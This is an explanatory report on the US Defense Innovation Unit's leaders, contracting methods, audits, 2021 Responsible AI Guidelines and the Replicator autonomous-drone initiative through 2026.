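# The Directors of the Defense Innovation Unit and Military AI, 2015–2026

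## What is the Defense Innovation Unit, and who has led it?

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is the office of the US Department of Defense that looks for commercial technology the military could use, tests it with the armed forces and helps them buy it. (The Trump administration has called the department the Department of War since 2025, though only Congress can change its legal name.) DIU's projects have ranged from small indoor drones to software that spots interference with satellite navigation. Ash Carter, then Secretary of Defense, set up the unit in April 2015 as Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, or DIUx. In April 2021 it had only 62 staff, 36 of them military, according to Defense One's *Biden Nominee for Pentagon Weapons Buyer Under Investigation* (2021). Nine people have run it, four of them as acting heads.

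### Founding and relaunch

The technology the Pentagon wanted increasingly came from companies that did not work for it. *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal spending for Congress, traces the unit's founding to a fear that the United States would lose its military edge unless it could draw on commercial markets, especially Silicon Valley start-ups. Carter therefore put the office in Mountain View, California, among the companies it was supposed to attract. Relations with them had been distant, and one senior official said Carter was the first defence secretary to visit the area in 20 years.

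George Duchak, a veteran defence official, ran the office with Rear Admiral Brian Hendrickson, a Navy SEAL, for about its first year, until Carter replaced them both in May 2016. Officials told reporters that DIUx had by then met 500 entrepreneurs and helped with 20 purchases from companies other than the usual defence contractors. But according to Breaking Defense's *SecDef Carter Unveils DIUX 2.0; Cans Current Leadership*, the armed services' deputy information chiefs struggled on the day of the change to name much that the office had done for them, and two thought it too early to judge. David Slayton of the Hoover Institution had complained in 2015 that the Pentagon's approach to Silicon Valley was "too traditional".

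Carter responded by bringing in people who had worked in both the military and the technology industry. Raj Shah, an Air National Guard F-16 pilot and former director of strategy at the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, took charge as "managing partner", the most senior of a team of four. Duchak was the first director, though some accounts give Shah that title. Carter also added a Boston office and a unit of military reservists with technology jobs, led by Apple vice president Doug Beck, who returned seven years later to run the whole organisation. The budget request was only $30 million.

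### How the office buys

The lasting result of the relaunch was a contracting method. Ordinary federal procurement can take a long time and can require a company to keep special accounts for the government, which deters many commercial firms. DIU instead uses other transaction agreements, contracts that Congress has largely exempted from the normal procurement rules and thus from some of the oversight that goes with them. In 2016 DIU created a competition called the commercial solutions opening to award these agreements.

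The process starts when a military partner brings a problem to DIU, whose staff work out what the partner really needs and whether companies already sell something close to it. DIU then posts a broad description of the problem, without a detailed specification, and accepts responses for about ten days. Companies respond with a brief written pitch of up to about five pages, or a presentation of up to about 15 slides. DIU and its partner invite the promising companies to pitch, ask the best of those for a full proposal, then negotiate and sign a prototype agreement. The company then has one to two years to show that its product works. If it does, the military can give the company a production contract without holding a second competition.

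That last step matters a lot to a small company and its investors. A former official told Defense One in 2025 that investors had long avoided defence start-ups because the armed services tended to give mass production contracts to one or two large incumbents, regardless of who had the better idea.

The method also lets DIU back several approaches at once. DIU received 132 proposals for Hybrid Space Architecture, a project to pass data between government and commercial satellite networks, and had signed nine agreements by the end of fiscal year 2023. It signed four agreements for Harmonious Rook, which used commercial data and machine learning to detect GPS disruption. Three of these were for different customers with different needs. The project's military partner told GAO that it would have struggled to choose a supplier without DIU's knowledge of the industry, because the AI market was changing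 so fast.

Speed is DIU's main selling point, but the office is slower than its reputation suggests. DIU aims to sign an agreement within 60 to 90 days of receiving a company's proposal. GAO reviewed awards from fiscal years 2016 to 2023 and found that 85% took longer than 90 days, with an average of about 172 days. DIU officials kept the target but conceded that it was an ideal they could not reach soon. GAO's finding measures DIU against its own goal, so it does not show whether the office is faster than the rest of the Pentagon.

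The Pentagon has adopted the method well beyond DIU. Its November 2025 acquisition strategy made commercial solutions openings and other transaction agreements the default way to buy software, as Owen West, then DIU's director, told Congress in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (West, 2026).

### The succession of directors

By law the Secretary of Defense appoints the director, and the Senate has no vote. The post has changed hands often.

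| Leader | In charge | Earlier career | Main change | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Duchak | 2015 – May 2016 | Defence official | Opened the Silicon Valley office | Carter replaced him |
| Raj Shah | May 2016 – early 2018 | F-16 pilot; Palo Alto Networks | Commercial solutions opening | Left |
| Sean Heritage (acting) | Early 2018 – September 2018 | Navy officer | DIUx became DIU | Brown took over |
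| Michael Brown | September 2018 – September 2022 | Technology executive | Many more projects | Left after about four years |
| Mike Madsen (acting) | September 2022 – spring 2023 | DIU manager | Interim period | Beck took over |
| Doug Beck | Spring 2023 – August 2025 | Apple vice president; Navy Reserve captain | "DIU 3.0" | Resigned, reportedly under political pressure |
| Emil Michael (acting) | August 2025 – spring 2026 | Uber executive; Pentagon technology chief | Field activity status | West took over |
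| Owen West | Spring 2026 – October 2026 | Marine; Goldman Sachs trader; Pentagon official | Seven technology priorities became three | On leave for another Pentagon post |
| Travis Metz (acting) | Since October 2026 | Venture capital investor | None reported yet | In post |

After Shah left, Heritage, a Navy captain, ran the office for some months, during which it dropped "Experimental" from its name. Brown took over on 24 September 2018. He had run companies in cybersecurity, software and data storage, then spent two years at the Pentagon as a White House innovation fellow. By his own account, the number of projects grew from 15 to 95 under him. In November 2021, while Brown was director, DIU published its Responsible AI Guidelines, worksheets for applying the Pentagon's ethical principles to DIU's own projects.

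As the office grew, its hiring got Brown into trouble. Bob Ingegneri, who resigned as DIU's chief financial officer in May 2020, alleged that the office tailored jobs to favoured candidates, including him, and evaded competition rules to employ friends. A second, unnamed person supported his allegations. Some of what they objected to was open policy. A 2017 Pentagon memo had given the office special hiring flexibility, and in 2021 only six of its 26 civilian staff had come through the ordinary competitive process.

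DIU first investigated the complaint internally. Brown directed the inquiry and approved its conclusions in January 2021, although some of the allegations concerned him. Pentagon rules required DIU to refer such a complaint to the department's inspector general, but it had not done so.

In April 2021 President Biden nominated Brown as under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, the Pentagon's top buyer. Defense One reported the complaint within weeks, and the inspector general opened a formal investigation on 21 June. Brown withdrew in July, writing that the inquiry was likely to last more than a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Mike Brown Withdraws As Acquisition Nominee* (2021).

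The investigation lasted more than a year and cleared Brown. DoD OIG's *Report of Investigation* (2022) describes interviews with ten witnesses and a review of more than a million documents. Investigators examined the selection of 28 candidates that Brown had taken part in or known about, and found no sign that he had favoured friends or improperly influenced the process. The complainant told them he did not think the individual issues were illegal. A witness who spoke of perceived favouritism said she knew of no improper personnel practice. The one concrete lapse was a $3,000 bonus to an employee, partly for earlier work as a contractor, which the employee repaid. The inspector general's office wrote on 9 September 2022 that it had not substantiated the allegations. Brown had left DIU days earlier, as C4ISRNet's *Inspector general clears former DIU chief of ethics allegations* (2022) noted,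 and had long since lost his chance at the acquisition job.

Madsen, one of Brown's managers, held the post until Beck arrived in the spring of 2023. Beck had led the reserve unit until 2019 and had worked at Apple, Charles Schwab and McKinsey. In August 2023 he announced "DIU 3.0". He argued that DIU had already shown that commercial products could solve military problems, but that the effect had been limited because too few reached the forces in quantity. DIU would now focus on the gaps that senior commanders considered most serious. Beck placed staff inside the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region, and gave DIU a central part in Replicator, the Pentagon's plan to field cheap autonomous systems in large numbers.

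Beck submitted his resignation on Friday 22 August 2025 and told staff in a goodbye email on Monday 25 August that it was his last day. Politico reported that he gave no reason, according to Raw Story's *Another sudden resignation rocks Pete Hegseth's Pentagon*. Defense One's *DIU leader exits, leaving behind a blueprint for faster tech* (2025) cited Defense Department sources who attributed the resignation to political pressure, and a Reuters report that Pentagon officials had raised concerns about Beck's donations to Democrats. One defence official said that Beck had hoped to stay.

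This account comes entirely from unnamed sources, and neither Beck nor DIU commented. It is still plausible, because Beck was a Biden-era appointee and Breaking Defense's *Doug Beck out as DIU chief* (2025) reported several earlier rounds of rumours that he would leave. A policy dispute is a weaker explanation, since Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had spent the spring and summer extending DIU's methods to the rest of the department. A March memo had given the DIU director a formal role in planning that expansion.

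Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who was already under secretary for research and engineering, became acting director. In January 2026, Hegseth announced Owen West as the permanent director. West, a Marine veteran and former energy trader, had been assistant secretary for special operations from 2017 to 2019. More recently, he had led the Pentagon's part of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting drive, and then its push to buy cheap drones. In July 2026, he cut the office's technology priorities from seven to three, and artificial intelligence was no longer a separate priority, according to Bennet (2026), in *New DIU Director Owen West Leading Agency's Tech Priority Realignment*.

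West ran DIU day to day only briefly. At the start of October he took what a source called a "leave of absence" to prepare the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, and his deputy, Travis Metz, became acting director. Metz spent 25 years in venture capital and private equity, founded an AI consulting firm, and led the billion-dollar Drone Dominance Program (Vincent, 2026, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*). On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) still described West as on leave from the DIU post. The Pentagon does not appear to have named anyone to replace Metz.

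### What the auditors could measure

The most complete outside review of DIU's work is GAO's February 2025 audit. GAO began the audit in May 2023. It analysed DIU's award data for fiscal years 2016 to 2023, interviewed officials and users, and examined six of the larger projects in detail. Findings from those six projects cannot be generalised to the whole portfolio, and the counts of successes come from DIU itself.

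In those eight years DIU awarded 450 prototype agreements, on which the government committed about $1.7 billion. Sixty-two of them, or 14%, led to production awards, the step DIU calls transition. The audit also gives a success rate of 51%, but that rate is based on projects rather than agreements, and includes only projects in which at least one company had finished its prototype. (The audit's summary page describes it more loosely as 51% of completed prototypes.) A project may contain several agreements, and many of the 450 were still running.

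DIU's success rate depends on whether projects or agreements are counted. In the Navy's small undersea vehicle project, two companies finished prototypes in 2019, and one won a production contract in 2023. That is one success out of one by project but one out of two by agreement, and there were none before 2023. So 14% understates DIU's success, and 51% probably overstates it. Officials thought a rate of around half reflected a sensible amount of risk, since a prototype can work well and still find no long-term funding. Neither figure measures how much equipment reached the troops. The $5.5 billion that DIU reports for its production deals is the most the military could spend under them.

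DIU's funding then grew faster than any means of judging how it was used. DIU and its component organisations had $87 million in research, development and testing funds in fiscal year 2022, $185 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. About $589 million of the 2024 total was money for fielding that Congress added to the Pentagon's request. Until 2023, DIU's military partners had provided more than 90% of the funds for prototypes, so DIU was largely a broker for their money until the increase gave it a large budget of its own.

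GAO found that DIU could not tell whether it was succeeding. Three of its five performance goals before 2023 lacked a proper target or deadline. For example, DIU counted transitions but did not consistently say how many would be enough. New measures were due by February 2024 under the plan for DIU 3.0, but that September officials said they had still not set them. GAO made six recommendations, which DIU accepted. West told Congress in May 2026 that the office would "measure everything", but he gave no numerical targets in his testimony.

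### Whom the director answers to

Who can overrule the director matters more with a larger budget, and that has changed repeatedly. DIUx began on the acquisition side of the Pentagon. In the 2016 relaunch, Carter had it report directly to him so that it could largely bypass the acquisition bureaucracy. In 2018 it began reporting one level down, to the under secretary for research and engineering, and it did so for all of Brown's tenure. *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns* (Albon, 2025) reports that Lloyd Austin, Biden's defence secretary, moved it back under his own office in 2023.

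Congress then wrote the arrangement into law in December 2023. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the director is a principal staff assistant, or senior adviser, to the Secretary and reports to the Secretary "without intervening authority". The director may also give the Secretary an opinion without clearing it with anyone else in the department. This access is useful because the unit's job is to press the armed services to buy things they did not ask for, and the director can take disputes to the Secretary, who can order a service to give way.

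The law came under strain in 2025, when Michael became acting director but kept his job as under secretary. This made him head of both DIU and the office that had supervised it until 2023. He said at the time that DIU would stay independent and keep reporting to Hegseth (Maher, 2025). Hegseth's memo of 9 January 2026, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (Department of War, 2026), made Michael the department's sole chief technology officer and put six innovation offices into a system under his lead. It also began converting DIU into a field activity, a standing Pentagon body that provides a service to several branches of the military. DIU announced its new status on 14 January (Defense Innovation Unit, 2026).

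Descriptions of the result contradict one another. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*, on the technology chief's website, describes DIU as "operationally aligned under the CTO". Michael (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that the department had realigned DIU "under my leadership". At the same hearing, West called DIU a principal staff assistant by statute but accepted that it followed the technology chief's strategic direction. DefenseScoop's *'Accelerate like hell'* (2026) reported that DIU came under Michael's purview but that its director would still report to Hegseth.

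The memo's attachment gives the under secretary "overall supervision" of DIU's administration, resources and strategy, including planning and budgets, though this is subject to the director's rights under the 2023 law. It also requires him to review the office's strategy and portfolio every year. In the same memo, Hegseth cancelled the principal staff assistant status of the head of the Strategic Capabilities Office, a sister organisation. The DIU director kept the same status because, under that law, only Congress could remove it.

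By law the director reports to the Secretary, but the technology chief has strong influence over money and priorities. If the two disagree, the director's legal right may not help much. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* judged that DIU could, on paper, try to bypass Michael, but that Hegseth and his deputy were unlikely to be sympathetic. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the lines between the offices were blurring and predicted friction. When Metz took over in October 2026, an official told Vincent that DIU sat "in the same place" as before and that Metz would report directly to Hegseth. West, in his new job, would also report to Hegseth.

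## What do the 2021 Responsible AI Guidelines ask for, and did they work?

The Responsible AI Guidelines of November 2021 consist of a 33-page report and three worksheets of questions, which companies and officials answer as they plan, build and deploy a system. DIU wanted to turn five broad principles the Pentagon had already adopted into steps a project team could follow.

### From principles to worksheets

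The Secretary of Defense adopted the AI Ethical Principles in February 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the Pentagon, had worked on them for more than a year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Robinson and Hanna (2023), in *Responsible AI*, summarise the five roughly as follows:

- Responsible: people use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
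- Equitable: the department minimises unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness.
- Governable: the system does what its designers intended, and staff can detect unintended consequences and switch it off.

The wording is open to interpretation. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" because "appropriate" could mean many things, according to Input's *Pentagon has new suggestions, er, guidelines for ethical AI*. Shanahan, who still ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the vagueness kept the military from having to follow rules that new technology had made outdated.

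The vagueness of the principles was a practical problem for DIU. Its suppliers welcomed them but asked what they would have to do, as Jared Dunnmon, the technical director of DIU's AI team, recalled in Brookings' *Responsible AI from Principles to Practice* (2022). DIU began working on an answer in March 2020. It spent about 18 months on the guidelines with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, according to Vergun's *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*. Brown's AI staff drafted them, with Dunnmon leading the work and Bryce Goodman, also of DIU, as a co-author. The Software Engineering Institute (2022) named Carol Smith and Alexandrea Van Deusen as its researchers who helped.

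### What the worksheets ask

Each worksheet covers one stage of a project. Dunnmon went through the questions at the Brookings event. In the planning stage, before anyone builds anything, the team has to answer five:

- What exactly is the task, how will you measure performance in numbers, and what benchmark will you compare it with?
- Who owns the data, who has access to it, where did it come from, and is it relevant?
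- Who are the end users, who else has a stake in the system, and who is responsible for the mission it serves?
- How likely is the system to cause harm, and how serious would the harm be?
- How will you find and correct errors, and how will you roll the system back if it fails?

The benchmark is usually how people do the job now. If they do it badly, a mediocre AI system may help a lot, but if they do it well, the system has to be very good to add anything. Dunnmon told Federal News Network that a team that had not clearly defined its task, measure and benchmark could not judge whether the rest of the work was worth doing.

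During development, the team has to guard against deliberate or accidental manipulation of the data. It also has to decide how it will monitor and report performance after deployment, name who can make and certify changes, and prepare for outside audits.

The deployment worksheet describes a loop that runs for as long as the military uses the system. The team keeps checking that the task and data are still valid, reassessing possible harms, and testing quality and function. Dunnmon's reason was that developers usually cannot test an AI system in every situation where it will be used. The conditions they assumed may also change.

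### An example: tracking criminal networks

Dunnmon worked through one case from the 2021 report, a project to help analysts track transnational criminal organisations. Some machine learning models pick out the names of people, places and things in millions of documents. Others infer how two names in a sentence are connected, for example whether Bob has invested in Jane's company. Together they produce a knowledge graph, a map of connections that an analyst can search much faster than the documents.

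Planning starts with the task, which here is a human analyst's search for connections that might point to a crime. The team can measure how many of a set of known cases analysts find with the system, and how fast. But the system contains hundreds of models, and the team also has to measure each one and work out how its errors affect what the analyst sees, which Dunnmon called "a tricky question to answer". It has to ask whether its sources are as accurate as it first thought. The analysts are the end users, but anyone an investigation could affect is also a stakeholder, and the team has to consider the possible harm to them.

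Developers of such a system can attach the supporting document to each connection, so that an analyst can decide whether to believe the connection. They also need a way to return to an earlier model when a new one stops working, which is standard with commercial tools but sometimes difficult in government software. Someone has to be assigned to check the system's output.

DIU had not deployed the system by January 2022, so the third stage was still a plan. Dunnmon expected DIU would have to scale up all these checks. He had seen other projects where the system worked but nobody had budgeted enough to maintain it, or where maintenance cost more than the system was worth. He wanted teams to regard dropping a project as a good result in such cases, and said some people who saw what upkeep involved had doubted it was worth it.

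### DIU's trial in 2022

The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* is the best evidence on how the guidelines worked in practice. Eleven companies with active prototypes tried the worksheets that year.

DIU estimated that each worksheet took roughly two to six hours, varying widely with risk. A number of companies first sent answers too short for DIU to assess. Some feared for their trade secrets, and one was reluctant to explain how it checked its algorithm for unintended bias. DIU settled the matter by promising confidentiality and explaining that it needed a description of the company's measures, not its source code. Others consulted their lawyers repeatedly because they could not tell whether the guidelines were law. There was also confusion about standards, because several outside bodies had published their own for responsible AI and the Pentagon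 had not said which it accepted.

The estimate of hours leaves out most of the government's effort. Each project had a DIU programme manager, a technical expert and help from a dedicated team with technical and ethical expertise. DIU considered these experts integral to the trial's success, and an ordinary procurement office may not have them. DIU also had no systematic way to decide which projects were risky enough to need so much attention.

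The biggest gap came after deployment, the stage Dunnmon had called the most important. The third worksheet called for continuous checks, but in many cases the Pentagon lacked the people or tools to monitor a company's system and depended on the company to monitor itself. Military customers rarely set aside money for monitoring. Most companies that reached this stage were slow or reluctant to tell the government how they ran and maintained their models. As far as DIU knew, nobody had yet audited a deployed AI system anywhere in the defence establishment.

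DIU wrote that success means issues "have at least been surfaced and documented", whether or not anyone has resolved them, so a completed worksheet does not certify that a system is safe. DIU wanted companies to admit weaknesses without fear of legal or contractual penalties. This makes sense for a prototype, because a company that expects punishment will hide its problems. But someone still has to decide when a known problem is bad enough to stop the project, and the review reports no case in which that happened.

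DIU graded this trial itself, without a comparison group, and gave no figures for projects it changed or cancelled because of the worksheets. It found that companies with a good grasp of responsible AI tended to perform better overall, and recommended taking this into account when choosing suppliers. This is weak evidence, because there were only 11 companies and DIU judged both qualities. Dunnmon and Smith had written in Emerj's *The DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines* that the approach had accelerated programmes and "helped avoid potential bad outcomes", but they did not describe any such outcome. The trial is reasonable evidence that the questions reveal problems when experts are there to press for answers, but it provides no evidence on whether the finished systems were safer.

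### Three objections

No law requires anyone to follow the guidelines, although a DIU spokesperson called them "highly prescriptive" in VentureBeat's *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021). Breaking Defense linked them to a provision of the 2021 defence act, but that provision concerns the Pentagon's resources and expertise for ethical AI. Contracts give the guidelines some force. Dunnmon said that DIU could write them into a project's statement of work and milestones, and some contracts require a company to complete the worksheets to DIU's satisfaction. However, DIU also wants the prototype to succeed, and it is hard to demand complete candour from a company while holding its answers against it. By 2022 DIU was recommending that the Pentagon present the process to companies as "focused less on compliance".

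FedScoop's *DOD organizations plot implementation of ethical AI in new guidance* pointed out that the guidelines also apply only to DIU's contracts, a small fraction of military procurement. Goodman said in 2021 that DIU had already given the report to several civilian bodies, including the Department of Transportation and ethics groups at the Department of Justice and the tax authority, but that does not mean they adopted it.

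Heather Roff, the main author of the Defense Innovation Board's principles, was happy with what DIU had done with them. But Roff told the Brookings audience that DIU's push for quick prototypes could encourage the military to deploy one product after another without thinking about training, older equipment or how the forces would fight with the new products. Each decision might look good on its own, but together they could make the forces less effective. Roff also warned that people in the military do not often read documentation, which is a problem for DIU's method because it relies on worksheets.

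The most basic complaint in 2021 was that the guidelines do not specify which weapons the military should not build. MIT Technology Review noted that they do not cover autonomous weapons, which already had their own Pentagon directive. Goodman replied that the guidelines were never meant to be a cure-all. The report says that some national security systems "may have no route to responsible deployment" and that a team may properly decide not to pursue one, but it leaves the team to judge how much harm is too much.

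Roff used the 1971 Ford Pinto to show how such a judgement can go wrong. People burned to death in accidents, and by her account Ford found that compensation would cost less than a recall. She argued that a team needs an explicit moral measure of success as well as a financial one.

### What became of the guidelines

DIU's questions spread beyond DIU. The Pentagon's central AI office built a Responsible AI Toolkit, a website with assessment questions for each stage of a project and tools to help answer them. CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024) lists DIU's guidelines and worksheets among the materials the toolkit incorporates. The Department of Defense's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire* contains similar questions about who tracks changes in the conditions of use, what the rollback procedures are and who decides when to deactivate a system. The toolkit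 was also meant for combat systems. In slides from November 2023, Robinson and Hanna had contractors practise on an imaginary bid for software to recognise hostile forces in war zones.

The Pentagon had few people to run a wider toolkit. It reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published that October. In the same month the AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI, wrote Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The department's coordinating council on responsible AI, on which DIU had been active, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The meetings stopped before the Trump administration took office, so the change of government cannot fully explain the gap. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the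 gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

No independent study appears to have examined whether DIU's worksheets changed what companies built. The closest evidence is GAO's audit of the department as a whole, which is not encouraging. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials said AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines.

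The Pentagon's leaders, meanwhile, had changed their priorities. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) correctly reported that the document doesn't mention ethical use. The six-page memo never refers to ethics or to the Ethical Principles. In its one paragraph on "Responsible AI", the department rejects models with ideological "tuning" and models whose usage policies might limit lawful military applications, and orders officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days.

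Defense One overstated one point by counting responsible AI and ethics among the "blockers" that the strategy sets out to eliminate. The memo does not name either in its list of blockers, which covers data sharing, security approvals, testing and certification, contracting, hiring and "other policies" that hold up experimentation and fielding.

The memo does not repeal the Ethical Principles either, and in October GAO still described Responsible AI as the approach that implements them. But it makes both the principles and DIU's guidelines easier to change or waive. The AI office has to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo, and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that are not in statute. Those requirements presumably include DIU's worksheets, so the worksheets' lack of legal force matters more than it did in 2021.

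In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Pentagon said the office's mission had not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). But Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's redesigned website names only its head and his deputy, and that spokespersons would not describe other senior posts. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell who is now in charge of responsible AI.

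It is also unclear whether DIU still uses its own guidelines. At the end of the 2022 trial, DIU said it intended to continue and expand the work, but no later public source appears to show whether it did so or dropped the worksheets.

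## What did Replicator and the later drone programmes deliver?

DIU was buying partly autonomous machines long before Replicator. One of its first projects was a small commercial drone that could fly itself through tight spaces, including indoors, to look for threats, according to GAO. The Navy's small undersea vehicle detects and identifies objects on the sea floor. In November 2024 officials said three of the four prototypes from Harmonious Rook, the AI project on GPS disruption, were supplying data for military operations. These projects were modest, with DIU and its partners committing $16.9 million to the undersea vehicle and $8.3 million to Harmonious Rook by the end of fiscal year 2023.

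In these programmes, "autonomous" can mean that software steers a drone along a route, coordinates it with other drones or picks out a target. Many military drones do none of this, and a person flies them by remote control while watching video from the drone's camera. The Pentagon intended Replicator to deliver autonomous systems, whereas the Drone Dominance Program mainly buys drones that people fly.

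### Replicator's goal and DIU's role

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023 as a plan to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, across several domains such as air and sea. The systems had to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. Hicks wanted to counter China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Cheap drones can also force an enemy to fire missiles that cost much more than the drones they destroy.

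The initiative came from Hicks's office, not from DIU. *Move Fast and Scale*, which Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, published in June 2026, describes how she worked out the plan with one adviser and agreed it with Admiral Christopher Grady, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They kept it from most of the department until the announcement so that nobody could weaken it.

Hicks and Grady chaired a steering group that met every quarter, and Hicks approved the systems. Beck chaired the working group below it, which met about once a month and carried out the initiative. Hicks called DIU the "engine room". Its staff looked for technical and bureaucratic obstacles and brought together the officials needed to remove them. The armed services proposed systems and ran most of the purchases.

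Beck told Congress in May 2025 that DIU had "led" Replicator. It led the daily coordination but not the choice of weapons. DIU had more direct control over some of the drone boats and the swarm software because it ran competitions for both, and both later had problems.

Replicator moved faster than usual. Normally a regional command, the Joint Staff and one of the services each confirm in turn that the military needs something. Confirming the need and choosing a system can take one to two years. For Replicator, officials confirmed the need together on a secure call. Hicks approved the first systems in December 2023, and the first deliveries followed in the spring of 2024. The budget was about $1 billion over two years.

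### What the Pentagon chose

The Pentagon never published a full list. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, includes:

- AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which circles in the air before diving into its target
- Anduril's Altius-600, which the Marine Corps bought as a loitering munition
- Anduril's Ghost-X and Performance Drone Works' C-100, both small reconnaissance drones
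- reportedly, Anduril's Dive-LD, an undersea vehicle

Officials also confirmed that they had chosen drone boats.

Some of these were existing products that only had to be produced in larger numbers. Aditi Kumar, DIU's second-in-command until early 2025, pointed out at an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that Switchblade was already in use in Ukraine. But buying more drones does not produce a swarm, because a commander with a thousand drones from several makers would need many operators unless software could take over part of the work.

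In 2024, DIU ordered prototypes of that software from Anduril, L3Harris Technologies and Swarm Aero for "automated coordination of swarms of hundreds or thousands" of unmanned machines, according to Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024). Drones of different types were meant to share out a task among themselves, without a separate pilot directing each one. DIU hired four more companies, including the satellite firm Viasat, to make the command links harder to break. DefenseScoop reported that 119 companies had competed for the communications work.

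This turned out to be harder than buying the drones. Kumar said that after Hicks promised thousands of systems, everyone focused on hardware, but "the real challenge ended up being on the software side". T.S. Allen, an Army officer who ran the first phase of Replicator at DIU, said his team spent about six months just gathering data that the department kept in many different places. Kumar thought the technology became much more complex once more than about 30 systems had to work together.

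### Hundreds instead of thousands

By the August 2025 deadline, the military had apparently received hundreds of systems, not thousands. The best evidence is Allen's statement at Brookings that his team had delivered "hundreds of drones" and put "thousands more on contract" by the time he left DIU early that summer. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) attributed the same estimate to several current and former officials, but the Pentagon would not give a number. The Congressional Research Service also wrote that the military had fielded only hundreds, but its only source was one former official, apparently Allen. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number was classified.

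So the estimate has less support than its repetition suggests. Allen's figure dates from some weeks before the deadline, and more systems could have arrived in July and August. But Beck had told Congress in May to expect "multiple thousands" that summer, and if they had arrived, somebody would probably have said so, even with the details classified. Hicks and Sherman write that they "cannot say for sure" whether the Pentagon met the goal on time, and suggest it may have met it since.

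The boat tests in California that summer went badly. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), quoting Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that in June support vessels towed drone boats out to sea with their engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off. One drone boat suddenly accelerated, capsized the vessel towing it and threw the captain into the water. In July a drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix its software, another one hit it and vaulted over its deck.

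A Reuters report, published in Dawn as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), cited a source who blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including communication problems between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. DIU then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the three companies building its swarm software.

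Some of the trouble came from how ambitious the American plans were. The United States wanted boats that could move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each. According to Reuters, the sea drones that Ukraine has used against Russia's Black Sea Fleet are mostly remote-controlled and cost close to $250,000 each.

The Wall Street Journal reported, in passages quoted by Responsible Statecraft, that some Replicator systems were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to build in quantity, and that some were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones, the main capability that would have distinguished Replicator from a bulk purchase.

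Replicator's defenders answer that accidents are part of testing. "They're blowing up some boats," Kumar said, adding that this was what risk-taking looked like. Hicks and Sherman point out that more than 30 companies won contracts, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry. They also note that Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, which disrupted a plan that depended on normal funding.

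Beck told Congress that DIU and the Army had taken small reconnaissance drones from idea to first fielding in six months, with $15 million from DIU. Allen described a brigade that had no modern drones when its commander took over and a year later counted Replicator's among its most lethal weapons. (The brigade's staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing.)

These gains are real, but Hicks set a public number and a deadline, and the people who now say the number was not the main point are mostly those who ran the programme. Their claim that Replicator changed how the Pentagon buys is convincing on speed but much weaker on autonomy, since the software to command thousands of drones together was not ready by the deadline.

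### Where Replicator went

In September 2024 Austin chose defence against small drones as Replicator's second phase, to protect the most important bases and concentrations of troops. On 27 August 2025 Hegseth moved its resources to the new Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which was to spend them in collaboration with DIU. The task force announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026.

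Replicator's first phase went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new division of Special Operations Command. The Wall Street Journal gave delays as one reason for the move, as Hicks and Sherman acknowledge. In August 2025 a DIU official had described the change as the transfer of a "prototype effort" to the armed services. Both accounts may be true, because Hicks had planned a two-year effort. In December 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, said Replicator was "very much alive" and that his forces were using it in exercises.

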